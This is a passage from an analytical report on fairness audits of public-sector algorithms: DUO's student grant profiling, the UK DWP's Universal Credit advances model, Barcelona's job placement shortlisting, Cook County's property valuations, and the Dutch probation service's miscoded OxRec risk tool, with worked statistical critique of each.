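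A criterion can pass this step and still affect one group more than others. In 2014 about 42% of students living within a kilometre of their parents had a non-European background, compared with 11% of those living more than 50 kilometres away. DUO would therefore have had to show that a less harmful method would not have worked and that the gain justified the burden on students. It could point out that 39% of the students it selected in 2014 had misused the grant, compared with 3.6% in the random sample. But the 39% reflects both the score and the hand selection, so it doesn't show that the score was necessary.

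DUO never worked through these steps. In 2019, after the childcare benefits scandal, it checked whether the profile discriminated directly and concluded that it did not. It apparently didn't consider indirect discrimination, and it had no rule for how large a disparity would need justifying.

The government told the Tweede Kamer (2024) that education type had not been a justified criterion, but that the Dutch equal treatment act does not cover it. A vocational student of Dutch origin therefore has less legal protection than a classmate who can show a link with ethnic origin. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) argues that the profile discriminated by both race and socio-economic status.

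According to Cursor's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*, DUO replaced the profile with random checks and is designing a new process. Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission* reports that a state commission has since advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling in public services. If DUO does return to a profile, Algorithm Audit wants it to draw a larger random sample first. If misuse were twice as common in a group making up 22% of students (7.4% against 3.7%), DUO would need to check about 2,050 students at random to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than five times the 2014 sample, but fewer students than DUO officials selected for visits that year.

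## Audits in Britain and Barcelona

The Dutch student finance agency had no data on its students' origins. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions asks Universal Credit claimants optional equality questions, but too few of the people its model flagged had answered them, so its fairness assessment covers only one protected characteristic, age. In Barcelona, an auditing firm had the city's records on sex, age and country of origin, but could not inspect the software that searched them.

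### A model for advance payments

An advance is a repayable payment that tides a new claimant over until their first regular payment. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion. Staff used to check every claimant's circumstances in person before paying an advance. After the department let people apply online, it received about 100,000 fraudulent requests in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million, according to a letter to members of parliament from its most senior official (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*).

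The model has scored requests since May 2022, and the department withholds payment on a flagged request until a caseworker responds. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), age is the only protected characteristic the model uses, and it is included because it can affect how much a claimant receives. The department feeds the caseworkers' decisions back into the model, so its training data also have the selective labels problem.

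The Department for Work and Pensions measures performance using a control group that combines random samples of low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". Caseworkers refuse flagged requests 2.9 times as often as requests in the combined sample. If the sample contained equal numbers of each kind, unweighted, that ratio could not exceed 2. For example, if caseworkers refused 20% of the high-risk requests and none of the others, they would refuse 10% of the sample, giving a ratio of 2. The department must therefore have sampled both kinds at the same rate or reweighted the results. Either way, the sample provides an estimate of the share of all requests that caseworkers would refuse. Splitting it by age or nationality would also give each group's base rate, but the department published no such split.

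### How the department compared groups

The assessment covers requests scored between 1 April 2024 and 31 March 2025. If someone made several requests, the department picked one at random to keep the observations independent.

The department compared groups using two impact ratios, which it called "relative likelihoods". One compares flag rates, and the other compares the share of flags that ended in a refusal, which is 100% minus the false discovery rate. For each characteristic, the department used the group with the most requests as the comparison group, because a large group gives a steadier ratio. For age, that was people aged 35 to 44, who also had the lowest flag rate of any age group. The choice of comparison group can change whether a ratio is above or below the limit. People aged 45 to 54 were 1.35 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but only 1.19 times as likely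 as those aged 25 to 34.

A gap counts as "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25, thresholds based on the four-fifths rule. The department also computed a 95% confidence interval for each ratio, but published only whether the interval excluded 1. It left out the interval limits, rates and group sizes, so outsiders can't check the calculations.

The department analyses a characteristic only if it has data for at least 70% of people. Too few flagged claimants answered the equality questions, so the assessment has no results for race, sex or disability. Even with a 70% response, if 20% of those who answer belong to some ethnic group, the group's share of everyone flagged could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. With a 60% response, the range would be 12% to 52%. The department could have published ranges like these for the missing characteristics.

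It also compared three characteristics that it regards as unprotected: nationality, reported illness, and whether the claim came from a couple. Its reasons for the last two are sensible, since an illness may not meet the legal definition of a disability and couples who claim together may not be married. Its reason for nationality is that the Equality Act 2010 mentions it without protecting it, which is hard to reconcile with section 9 of the Act, where race is defined to include nationality.

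The department didn't examine combinations of characteristics, saying it had only one protected characteristic. But it had age, nationality, illness and couple status for the same requests, and with close to a million requests a year it could have examined them in combination. It concedes that a gap found on one characteristic may be due to another.

### The published ratios

| Group | Comparison group | Ratio of flag rates | Ratio of correct flags | Department's reading |
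|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
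| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

Every ratio except 0.97 is significantly different from 1.

The department calls an outcome "good" when both ratios are on the same side of 1. It takes this as a sign that the model flags a group about as often as fraud occurs in that group's claims. That doesn't follow. If the model caught the same share of fraud in two groups and flagged each in proportion to its fraud rate, its flags would be right equally often in both, so the second ratio would be 1 whatever the first was.

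By that standard, the department's worst classification is for couples. The model flagged couples only 17% less often than single claimants, but its flags on couples were right only about a quarter as often. If 20% of flags on single claimants led to a refusal, fewer than 5% of flags on couples did. The model would then stop about 20 honest couples for each couple whose request caseworkers refused, compared with four honest single claimants for each single claimant they refused. Under the department's test, this is a good outcome because both ratios, 0.83 and 0.24, are below 1.

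If fraudulent requests were about 2.2 times as common among claims in the names of non-UK nationals, proportional flagging would produce the ratios for this group that the department calls inconsistent. This interpretation assumes that caseworkers judge the flagged claims correctly. If they ask for documents that foreigners find harder to supply, some refusals are mistakes that the ratio counts as correct flags. The comparison is also an outcome test, so infra-marginality could distort it.

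The department says that flags on UK and non-UK nationals were equally likely to be right, because the ratio of 0.97 is not significantly different from 1. A non-significant result can't establish this by itself, but there are probably enough cases here to support the claim. According to Schofield, caseworkers refused around 7,000 flagged requests in three years, or about 2,300 a year. If a quarter of a year's refusals concerned non-UK nationals, the interval would run from about 0.88 to 1.07, well inside the department's band.

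The department warns that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a request in the name of a 20-year-old may come from someone of a different age. This is a fair reason not to read the table as a ranking of groups by honesty, but it doesn't help an honest 20-year-old whose claim resembles the ones fraudsters invent.

### What the ratios reveal about the hidden rates

No flag rate can exceed 100%, so if the model flagged people aged 66 and over 49.24 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, it flagged at most 2.03% of the younger group. Another age group's flag rate could then exceed the younger group's by at most half a percentage point and stay within the department's band.

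The department advises caution about the ratio of 49.24 because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data. That is still about 1,000 people, since the model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. If the comparison group's flag rate were 1%, the model would have flagged about 490 of the 1,000, and the 95% interval for the ratio would run from roughly 46 to 52. Chance can't explain a gap of this size.

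These claimants are unusual because they qualify through a younger partner or have moved from tax credits, an older benefit. One possible explanation is that the training data included few people like them, but the department withholds that data. The flags were also mostly wrong. Flags on people aged 25 to 34 were right 1.22 times as often as flags on the comparison group, so the comparison group's flags were right at most about 82% of the time. Caseworkers therefore approved at least four in five of the flagged requests from people aged 66 and over, and more than half of those from people aged 55 to 65.

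The assessment does not give the number of honest claimants the model stopped, but it can be roughly estimated. The department estimates that fraud and error on advances came to between zero and £60 million in 2024/25, or at most 7.5% of the money paid. If at most 7.5% of requests were also fraudulent, then at most 22% of flagged requests were fraudulent, since the rate among flagged requests was 2.9 times the overall rate. With about 2,300 refusals a year, the model would have flagged at least 10,500 requests, at least 8,000 of them honest. The £60 million covers only fraud that got past the controls, so fraud may have been more common among incoming requests, and the model may have stopped fewer honest claimants.

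### The verdict and the dispute

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model. It cited as reasons that a person decides every request, that delays are short and that the model does better than random selection. It also said that the model was working less well than expected for some groups, and promised to retrain it and repeat the analysis.

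The National Audit Office reads the same figures more critically. It notes that a referral makes claimants find and provide extra evidence, and that this burden falls disproportionately on the groups the model flags too often. The department gives only one median delay for all claimants, so the figure doesn't show whether delays differ between groups.

An earlier analysis, from February 2024, caused a sharper dispute. The department released a redacted version to the Public Law Project, a legal charity. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis found significant gaps in both referrals and outcomes for age, disability, marital status and nationality, but concluded there was no immediate concern of unfair treatment. The department treated all four as protected characteristics in that analysis, but only age a year later.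 The redactions hid which groups fared worse, so the 2025 tables were an improvement.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project accused the department of a "hurt first, fix later" approach. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, wants the department to stop using any tool with unexplained bias. The group relies partly on the gaps' statistical significance, which is weak evidence of harm in a dataset this large. The sizes of the gaps for older claimants and non-UK nationals support the criticism better.

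Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that Amnesty International told parliament the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" and then used this limitation as an excuse. An agency that lacks data on ethnic origin has not shown that its model treats ethnic groups alike. The 70% threshold protects readers from unreliable numbers, but it can't support a verdict of minimal concern for characteristics the department never tested.

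Selman also questioned whether the model saves enough to justify its use. Schofield puts the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, or about £1.7 million a year. On the rough estimate above, the department saved at most about £200 for each honest claimant it stopped. The department argues that its controls as a whole prevent far more fraud, but this doesn't show how much the model adds to the other controls.

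### Later documents

In 2026 the department prepared an assessment of the model's effectiveness. Trendall had reported that it would describe the retraining. The department sent the assessment to parliament's Public Accounts Committee in July, and the committee published it in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

In August, the IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into the model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that classified information had satisfied the IMA that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor. The IMA concluded that EU citizens covered by the withdrawal agreements were at no increased risk of disadvantage.

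The conclusion goes beyond that assurance. Amsterdam's first model didn't use nationality either, but it still flagged non-Dutch applicants far more often than Dutch ones. The IMA mentions the fairness assessment but not its ratio of 2.27. The assessment puts all non-UK nationals in one group, so the published figures don't show how often the model flags EU citizens.

In October, a member of parliament asked how many claims machine-learning models had referred for investigation, and what the results were by protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That may be accurate, since the advances model refers requests to caseworkers for review, but the reply gave no rates and did not answer the question about protected groups.

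The unanswered question will soon matter to more people. The National Audit Office counted four more models in development in 2025, including some to detect undeclared savings and partners. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), in November 2026 the department was testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review.

### Barcelona's job placement service

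Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with vacancies. When an employer sends a vacancy, one analyst turns it into keywords and filters, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, and draws up a shortlist from the results. The employer makes the final choice. Analysts can filter by sex and age, but nobody records which filters they use or which profiles the platform leaves out.

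Galdón-Clavell of the auditing firm Eticas published an audit of this process in August 2026. It covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The same person can appear many times, so the entries are not independent and the audit's p-values are probably too small. The British department avoided this problem by keeping one request per claimant.

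Men and women were hired at similar rates. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which gives an impact ratio of about 0.93, not significantly different from 1. But the agency doesn't systematically collect results from employers, so this comparison relies on its weakest records. Shortlisting, which the agency controls, was less even between men and women.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
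|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The mid-salary gap is far too large to be due to chance, but whether it breaks the four-fifths rule is uncertain. Even if all 497,000 entries had been for mid-salary jobs, the 95% interval for the ratio would have extended just past 0.80. The salary comparison must also leave out many entries with no recorded salary and a higher shortlisting rate, because analysts shortlisted 11.89% of men's entries overall but no more than 9.45% in any salary band.

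The gap was wider in some sectors. Women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies in real estate and architecture but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, an impact ratio of about 0.46. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points. The audit had no data on qualifications or experience, so it can't show whether analysts treated equally qualified men and women differently.

### Ten shortlisted entries

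Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of the entries for people registered as non-binary or other, compared with 11.89% for men, an impact ratio of 0.295. The non-binary or other group had 285 entries, of which analysts shortlisted 10. At the men's rate, they would have shortlisted about 34.

If the 285 entries are independent and the men's rate is exact, the 95% interval for the group's rate runs from 1.7% to 6.4%, and the interval for its ratio to the men's rate runs from 0.14 to 0.53. However, the entries are probably pairings of candidates with vacancies. If each person accounts for five entries, and one person's results have a correlation of 0.5, the data are worth about 95 independent entries, and the interval for the ratio widens to roughly 0.07 to 0.80. A disparity is still likely, but its size is very uncertain, and Galdón-Clavell rightly calls the finding indicative.

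The audit also reports that the agency forwarded none of these candidates to employers. This adds little evidence of a disparity, because forwarding was rare for everyone. At the rate for Spanish candidates, 0.518%, a group with 285 entries would have about a 23% chance of having none forwarded.

Some of the audit's figures are inconsistent. It reports that 24% of records lack gender, but also that men and women have more than 240,000 entries each, which would leave at most about 3% without one. It lists 242 candidates from outside the EU and gives their forwarding rate as 0.077%, which would be less than one person. These inconsistencies don't overturn the main results, but they make the small-group figures harder to trust.

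If the 24% figure is right, missing records could matter a lot for the smallest gaps. The shortlisting gap between men and women was 1.3 percentage points in 2022. Assuming the missing records were split evenly between the sexes, that gap would disappear if analysts had shortlisted the unrecorded women at a rate about four percentage points higher than the unrecorded men. Missing records could matter even more for non-binary candidates, since Galdón-Clavell suggests that some may have avoided disclosing their gender for fear of discrimination.

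### People missing from the pool

The Barcelona data include nobody aged 55 or over. An impact ratio can't show this, because the group's shortlisting rate would be zero shortlisted divided by zero registered, which is undefined. The ratio compares only people who reached the stage being tested, so a service that turned away everyone in this age group before registration would pass.

An auditor has to compare the applicant pool with an outside population to find such a gap. Galdón-Clavell used a survey of Barcelona's labour force from 2019 to 2021. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the labour force, so the chance that a random sample of 100 people from it would include none of them is less than one in ten million. Women made up 47.6% of the labour force and 51.5% of the pool, so the agency was reaching them.

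The comparison depends on choosing the right outside population, as the US Supreme Court found in the *Hazelwood* case on teachers. Many older workers have jobs and wouldn't register with a placement service. Unemployed people looking for work would be a better match, although no plausible benchmark would make the expected number zero. The pool also counts a person once for every vacancy, but the survey counts each person once.

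The most likely reason the data contain no older people is a rule. If analysts or employers had only preferred younger people, a few older ones should still appear among the 497,000 entries. A rule could have stopped older people from registering, or it could have removed their records when someone prepared the data, in which case the agency may have served them normally. Galdón-Clavell lists both possibilities and can't tell which is correct, but asking the agency how it exported the data might settle the question.

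### A gap that shrank with everyone's chances

The gap in shortlisting between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but the overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, perhaps because more people were applying for each vacancy. When everyone's rate halves, the gap in percentage points halves too, even though women's chances relative to men's stay the same.

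Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio was about 0.69 in 2017 and 0.87 in 2022. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69, the gap would have fallen to about 3.3 points. Lower shortlisting rates account for slightly more than half of the fall, and the rest is a real improvement in women's relative chances. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have failed the service in 2017 and passed it in 2022. Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or of a deliberate attempt to close the gap.

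The mid-salary ratio of 0.786 pools all five years, so it may describe the earlier years better than the latest ones. It is evidence about past candidates, but it is not enough to show that the agency was still treating women this way in 2022, let alone in 2026.

### Self-assessment and outside audit

The British department had the model, the caseworkers' decisions and a random sample of low-risk requests, while Eticas had no access to TalentClue's ranking method, the analysts' keywords or reliable hiring results. The department published its results less than four months after the year ended, and Eticas published almost four years after its last record.

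But the department also chose the measures, the comparison groups and the test of a good outcome, decided which numbers to publish, and then judged its own model. Each choice can be defended, but several weakened the conclusions a critic could draw, most clearly the decision to count couples as a success. Eticas published rates and several group sizes, so readers can recompute its ratios and find its inconsistencies. It has an interest too, since its business is auditing algorithms and it recommends continuous evaluation, which outside firms could support.

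Outside bodies have examined the British model, but their work does not replace the department's evidence. The Public Accounts Committee had a private briefing on the 2024 results, and the IMA relied on classified data. The National Audit Office explained the method and questioned what the figures meant for claimants, but presented no independent calculation of the gaps.

The department would do better to publish, for each group, how many requests it scored, flagged and refused, along with the results of the random sample. An outsider could then calculate every rate and interval in this section without seeing any individual claims. The department objects that disclosure could help fraudsters, but they can already see from its published ratios that the model flags couples, and people who report an illness, less often than others, so the counts behind those ratios would reveal little more.

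## Deployed models whose populations moved

The gap between men and women at Barcelona's job service shrank, but too few records of the process existed to explain why. The effect of a changing population on a model's fairness is much easier to see in Cook County, Illinois, because the county publishes the values its model assigns to homes, and these can be compared with sale prices. From 2018, the Dutch probation service scored suspects and offenders for their risk of reoffending, but it did not compare the scores with what those people later did.

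### One valuation system in three areas

An American homeowner's property tax depends on the value a public assessor assigns to the home. If the assessor values cheap homes at a larger share of their market price than it does expensive ones, the owners of cheap homes pay a higher tax rate. Cook County, which includes Chicago, had this problem for years. Until 2018 its assessor estimated values with simple regressions, one set per township, and staff then changed many of the estimates by hand without documenting the changes.

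A new assessor took office in late 2018 and replaced this process with a single machine-learning model that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and uses much finer location data. The county revalues only a third of its territory each year, so the new system reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023.

Liu (2026) used this schedule in *Fairness Drift* to estimate the system's effect. For each home sold, Liu divided the assessed value by the sale price, then measured the slope of the logarithm of this ratio against the logarithm of the sale price among homes in the same township. A slope of zero would mean that cheap and expensive homes had the same ratio on average. Chicago's slope in 2020 was about −0.43, which means that a home selling for twice as much as another had a ratio about 26% lower on average.

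Liu then compared the change in Chicago's slope after 2021 with the change over the same quarters in suburbs that the new system had not yet reached, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Subtracting the suburbs' change removes anything that affected the whole county equally, such as a pandemic shift in demand for cheap homes. The method assumes that without the reform, Chicago's slope would have moved in parallel with the suburbs' slopes, as it roughly did in the year before.

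| | Chicago, 2021 | Northern suburbs, 2022 | Southern suburbs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price slope before the new system | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.39 |
| Estimated change due to the new system | +0.216 | +0.03 to +0.05 | about +0.01 |
| Average valuation error before | 40.0% | 17.1% | 26.7% |
| Average valuation error after | 28.0% | 15.9% | 26.7% |

In Chicago, the new system removed about half of the over-assessment of cheap homes relative to expensive ones. Previously, a home that sold for twice as much as another had a ratio of assessed value to sale price about 26% lower. Under the new system, it was about 14% lower. The change appeared in the first quarter of 2021, lasted at least two years, and remained after owners' appeals. In the suburbs, the changes in the slope of this ratio against price were too small to distinguish from zero.

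The model may not account for all of the improvement from the 2021 reform, because that year the assessor also shifted whole groups of predicted values towards recent sale prices, which flattens the slope almost automatically. The slope was −0.45 under the values set in 2018, −0.21 in 2021, and −0.29 in 2024, when the county revalued Chicago without this step. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the extra step.

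The slope also exaggerates the unfairness of any system. A sale price includes some luck, such as an impatient seller or an eager buyer. Even if the assessor judged every home correctly, those that happened to sell low would look over-assessed and those that happened to sell high would look under-assessed, so a slope of zero is not a realistic target. If luck accounts for part of Chicago's −0.43, the reform removed more than half of the real distortion.

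Results by race depend on whether the auditor holds price constant. Before the pandemic, homes in Chicago neighborhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had higher assessment ratios on average, largely because many of them were cheap. Among homes that sold at the same price, those in these neighborhoods had lower ratios, because the old model pulled their values towards a low neighborhood average. The new system reduced this gap by about a third, but the estimate is imprecise (p = 0.12), and Liu found similar shifts at several suburban reassessments. The first comparison is closer to the tax burden residents faced, while the second is better for testing whether the model treated similar homes differently.

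### How the market got there first

In 2017 the southern suburbs were about as unfair to owners of cheap homes as Chicago, with a slope of −0.46. By 2020, before the county had revalued any homes there, the slope had moved to −0.38.

Suppose an assessor values a $100,000 home at $125,000 and a $400,000 home at $400,000. If the first home's price then rises by 60%, the second's rises by 25%, and the assessed values stay the same, the ratios of assessed value to price become 78% and 80%, so the unfairness almost disappears without anyone correcting it. Something similar happened in the southern suburbs, where prices nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022 in the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth.

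This matters for judging the new system because a reassessment discards the old values and starts again, so the improvement it can show depends on how bad those values had become. Liu split the slope into differences between neighborhoods and differences within them. The between-neighborhood part was −0.12 in Chicago just before its reform. In the southern suburbs it had risen from −0.23 in 2017 to +0.05 in 2022, which left nothing to correct in that part.

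Price growth in the cheapest southern neighborhoods then slowed from 24% in 2021 to 19% in 2022 and 4% in 2023, the year of the new values. The model had learned from the boom, so it set values too high in the neighborhoods where prices had been rising fastest. In Chicago, prices in cheap neighborhoods kept rising after the 2021 reassessment, so the same system set their values too low. Part of Chicago's apparent gain in fairness to owners of cheap homes therefore came from timing.

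The reassessment raised the between-neighborhood slope by 0.22 in Chicago and lowered it by 0.13 in the southern suburbs. About half of the 0.35 difference comes from the old values the system replaced, and half from how its new values turned out. Liu's evidence for the first half is stronger, because anyone can see the frozen values drift away from new sale prices. To explain why the new model added no accuracy in 2023, Liu had to rebuild similar models from archived data. The flexible model did as well as or slightly better than a simple regression until 2022, but did 0.7 percentage points worse in 2023, when the trend broke. These were not the county's own models, and Liu treats the result as a plausible account rather than a measurement.

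### Three areas and 176,567 sales

The Chicago estimate uses 176,567 sales. If the test treats the county's 38 townships as independent, the p-value is below 0.01. Liu's preferred method gives a p-value of 0.03 when the analysis accounts for neighborhoods' racial composition and 0.08 when it doesn't.

The methods disagree because the county made one decision for all of Chicago in 2021. Anything else that affected Chicago's slope that year would have affected all eight of its townships, so they are not eight separate tests of the reform. In a simple comparison of averages, if sales in the same area had a correlation of just 0.01 because they share shocks, the 176,567 sales in three areas would carry about as much information as 300 independent ones. A million more sales from the same areas would not raise that number. Liu's analysis removes shared changes in the average ratio, but shocks can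 also affect an area's slope.

Liu's preferred method, the wild cluster bootstrap, simulates such shocks. It assumes that the reform had no effect, multiplies the unexplained part of every sale in an area by the same random number, and estimates the effect again. The p-value is the share of these reruns with a result at least as extreme as the real one. The random number can take six values, so three areas allow only 216 combinations, which the 9,999 reruns repeat many times. Liu therefore describes the p-values as a robustness check.

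A stricter test repeats the estimate for each of the other areas, as if the county had reformed that one instead. Chicago's estimate is the largest of the three, so the p-value is one in three, the smallest this test can give with three areas, however many homes are sold.

The result therefore shouldn't be judged by the 0.03 or the 0.08 alone. The sales establish that Chicago's values became fairer, since Liu could compare the old and new values for the same homes. They are weaker evidence that the model caused the change, and weaker still about what it would do elsewhere. The same administration revalued the northern suburbs in 2019 and the southern suburbs in 2020 without the new system, and the slope moved by at most 0.05, which supports the view that the model caused the change in Chicago.

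The other deployments are better evidence of what the system does elsewhere than any p-value from Chicago, though they have problems too. By 2023 every area had been treated, so Liu had to compare the southern suburbs with areas that already used the system. The estimate stayed close to zero whichever area Liu used as the comparison. The difference between the effects in Chicago and the southern suburbs, 0.238, has a p-value below 0.01 with townships as the units and 0.11 with areas. When the county revalued the northern suburbs again in 2025, their slope improved by about 0.105, although the system's first use there had barely changed it.

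A benefits agency that switches on a model in three offices has only three independent units using it, even if the model scores 100,000 claims. Amsterdam had the same problem because its pilot covered one city and one summer. An agency with many offices can choose at random which ones start first. With six offices, there are 20 ways to choose the three that start, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. If only one office starts, the agency needs 20 offices to get a p-value that low.

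### Two formulas the wrong way round

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors, courts and prisons on suspects and offenders. One of their tools, OxRec, uses 13 characteristics, such as age, sex, employment and drug use, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within one or two years. It gives a percentage and a label of low, medium or high risk. The probation service used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

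In February 2026 the Dutch justice inspectorate published its investigation of the service's algorithms, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). It found three faults in the software, all present since the service introduced OxRec in 2018. The software applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and the other way round, which made people outside prison look riskier than the tool's developers intended and prisoners look less risky. It also counted people detained for less than six months as not detained, though this had no further effect because of the swap. Finally, it gave drug problems too little weight in the score for general reoffending, 0.512 instead of 0.571.

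The Inspectorate estimated the effect by running every combination of characteristics, more than 2.9 million, through both the service's formula and the intended one. For general reoffending, the risk label was too low in 14.4% of combinations and too high in 6.7%, so about 21% were in the wrong category. For violent reoffending, where the two formulas are more alike, about 6% were in the wrong category.

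These percentages give every combination equal weight, whether it fits thousands of young men or nobody, so they do not describe real people. The Inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), nevertheless says that the faults led to wrong risk estimates in about a quarter of recommendations.

Software faults account for only part of the 21%, and the report doesn't give a separate figure for them. The original OxRec used two further characteristics, migration background and severe mental illness. The Dutch version leaves out the first because using it would be direct discrimination, and the second because the developers had no Dutch data on it. The Inspectorate's simulation treats the version with both characteristics as correct, so some of the "errors" are cases in which the service declined to raise someone's score for having a migration background.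 The simulation covers every combination of characteristics, so half of its imaginary people have a severe mental illness, far more than in any real group of offenders.

### Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects

Even without software errors, OxRec would have estimated the risk of Dutch suspects from patterns in a different population. Its developers at Oxford University fitted it to data on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service applied it to prisoners, convicted people outside prison, and suspects who had not been convicted.

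Before the launch, the developers tested their formula on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. These people used more drugs and had committed more violent offenses than the Swedish prisoners, but they reoffended less. The tool was worse at telling reoffenders from others, with an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. The Dutch service defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. In Sweden, having a job meant paid work, but the Dutch version also counts volunteering and caring for one's children.

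Because the tool predicted too much reoffending in the Dutch data, the developers multiplied every predicted risk by a constant. This corrects the average but not errors that differ between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size and 25% of each reoffend, but the tool predicts 50% for the first and 30% for the second. Multiplying by 0.625 lowers the predictions to about 31% and 19%. The average is now correct, but the tool overstates the first group's risk by about six percentage points and understates the second's by the same amount.

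The Inspectorate compared the service's software with the intended formula, not with actual reoffending, so the 21% does not measure this problem. A tool without software faults can still mispredict reoffending among the people it scores.

OxRec uses income and a score for the person's neighborhood, both of which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards as likely stand-ins for race or nationality. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned about the neighborhood score in 2020. The service replied that OxRec didn't ask about ethnicity, but Amsterdam's first model later showed that this argument was weak. The service also said that the neighborhood score changed predictions by only 0 to 2 points on average. If that is right, the score may do little harm, but keeping it also has little benefit. The service never measured whether scores or errors differed by ethnic origin.

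The service used three other tools for men suspected or convicted of sex offenses. Researchers had tested one of them, STATIC-99R, on Dutch prisoners and patients from 1995 to 2002. It ranked them reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.74, but nobody checked whether its risk levels were right. Nobody had tested the other two, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, on a Dutch population. The Inspectorate found no faults in the tools' software, but officers could easily misread the results. "High risk" starts at 19.6% for STATIC-99R and at 50% for general reoffending in OxRec, and the software shows no percentage for the sex offense tools.

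### Why nobody noticed

The swapped formulas still produced believable numbers. EenVandaag's *Hoe werken tijdens celstraf ervoor zorgt dat gevangenen later minder snel opnieuw* (2026) reports that nearly half of Dutch ex-prisoners are in contact with the justice system again within two years, compared with about 34% of people after community service or probation supervision. If the correct formulas gave the two groups average risks of 48% and 34%, the swapped formulas would give 34% and 48%. OxRec labels any general risk between 30% and 50% as medium, so a typical member of either group would keep the same label.

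If the groups were equally large, the overall average would also stay at 41%. If four in five people were outside prison, it would rise from about 37% to 45%, and comparing it with actual reoffending would reveal the fault. The service made no such comparison after the launch. The developers' test could not have revealed the fault either, because they tested their own formula before the service used its software.

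Officers were not in a good position to catch the mistake, because they often don't learn whether someone they advised on has reoffended, and the software didn't show how much each characteristic contributed to the score. Their final judgment matched OxRec's in 78% of cases, but this doesn't confirm the scores, because the software displayed the result just before asking for the officer's judgment, and a training podcast compared an officer's own judgment to a coin toss. An audit that used officers' conclusions as the truth would have made a faulty tool look accurate.

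A simple software test would have caught the swap. The developers had published the formulas, so a programmer could have entered data for one invented prisoner and checked the answer by hand. A mismatch between the model and the population is harder to find, because finding one requires following real people for two years and comparing the results by group.

### The pause and the response

The Inspectorate told the service and the ministry about its first findings in mid-2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OxRec on February 12, 2026, the day the report became public. Asked in parliament about the delay, the government said that officers first needed new working arrangements to maintain the quality of advice, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026). The service kept using OxRec until then, although the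 Inspectorate judged that it was not using the tool responsibly.

The service accepted all the recommendations, which include retraining OxRec periodically and checking the software after every change. The sex offense tools stayed in use, but while OxRec is paused, officers assess risk with a structured questionnaire and have colleagues review their advice. According to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the service intends to bring OxRec back after making the improvements, and will examine whether income and neighborhood lead to discrimination.

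The ministry says that nobody can establish afterwards whether the faults changed an officer's advice or a court's decision. The service's director told the broadcaster Nieuwsuur that wrongly early releases or longer sentences were possible but very unlikely (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). Nobody has measured that likelihood. The ministry is probably right about individual cases, but the service could use the data collected since 2018 to recalculate past scores, count how many real people received the wrong label, and see whether officers' conclusions followed the wrong scores. The Inspectorate notes that the service could also have used this data to retrain the tool.

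### When an audit has to be repeated

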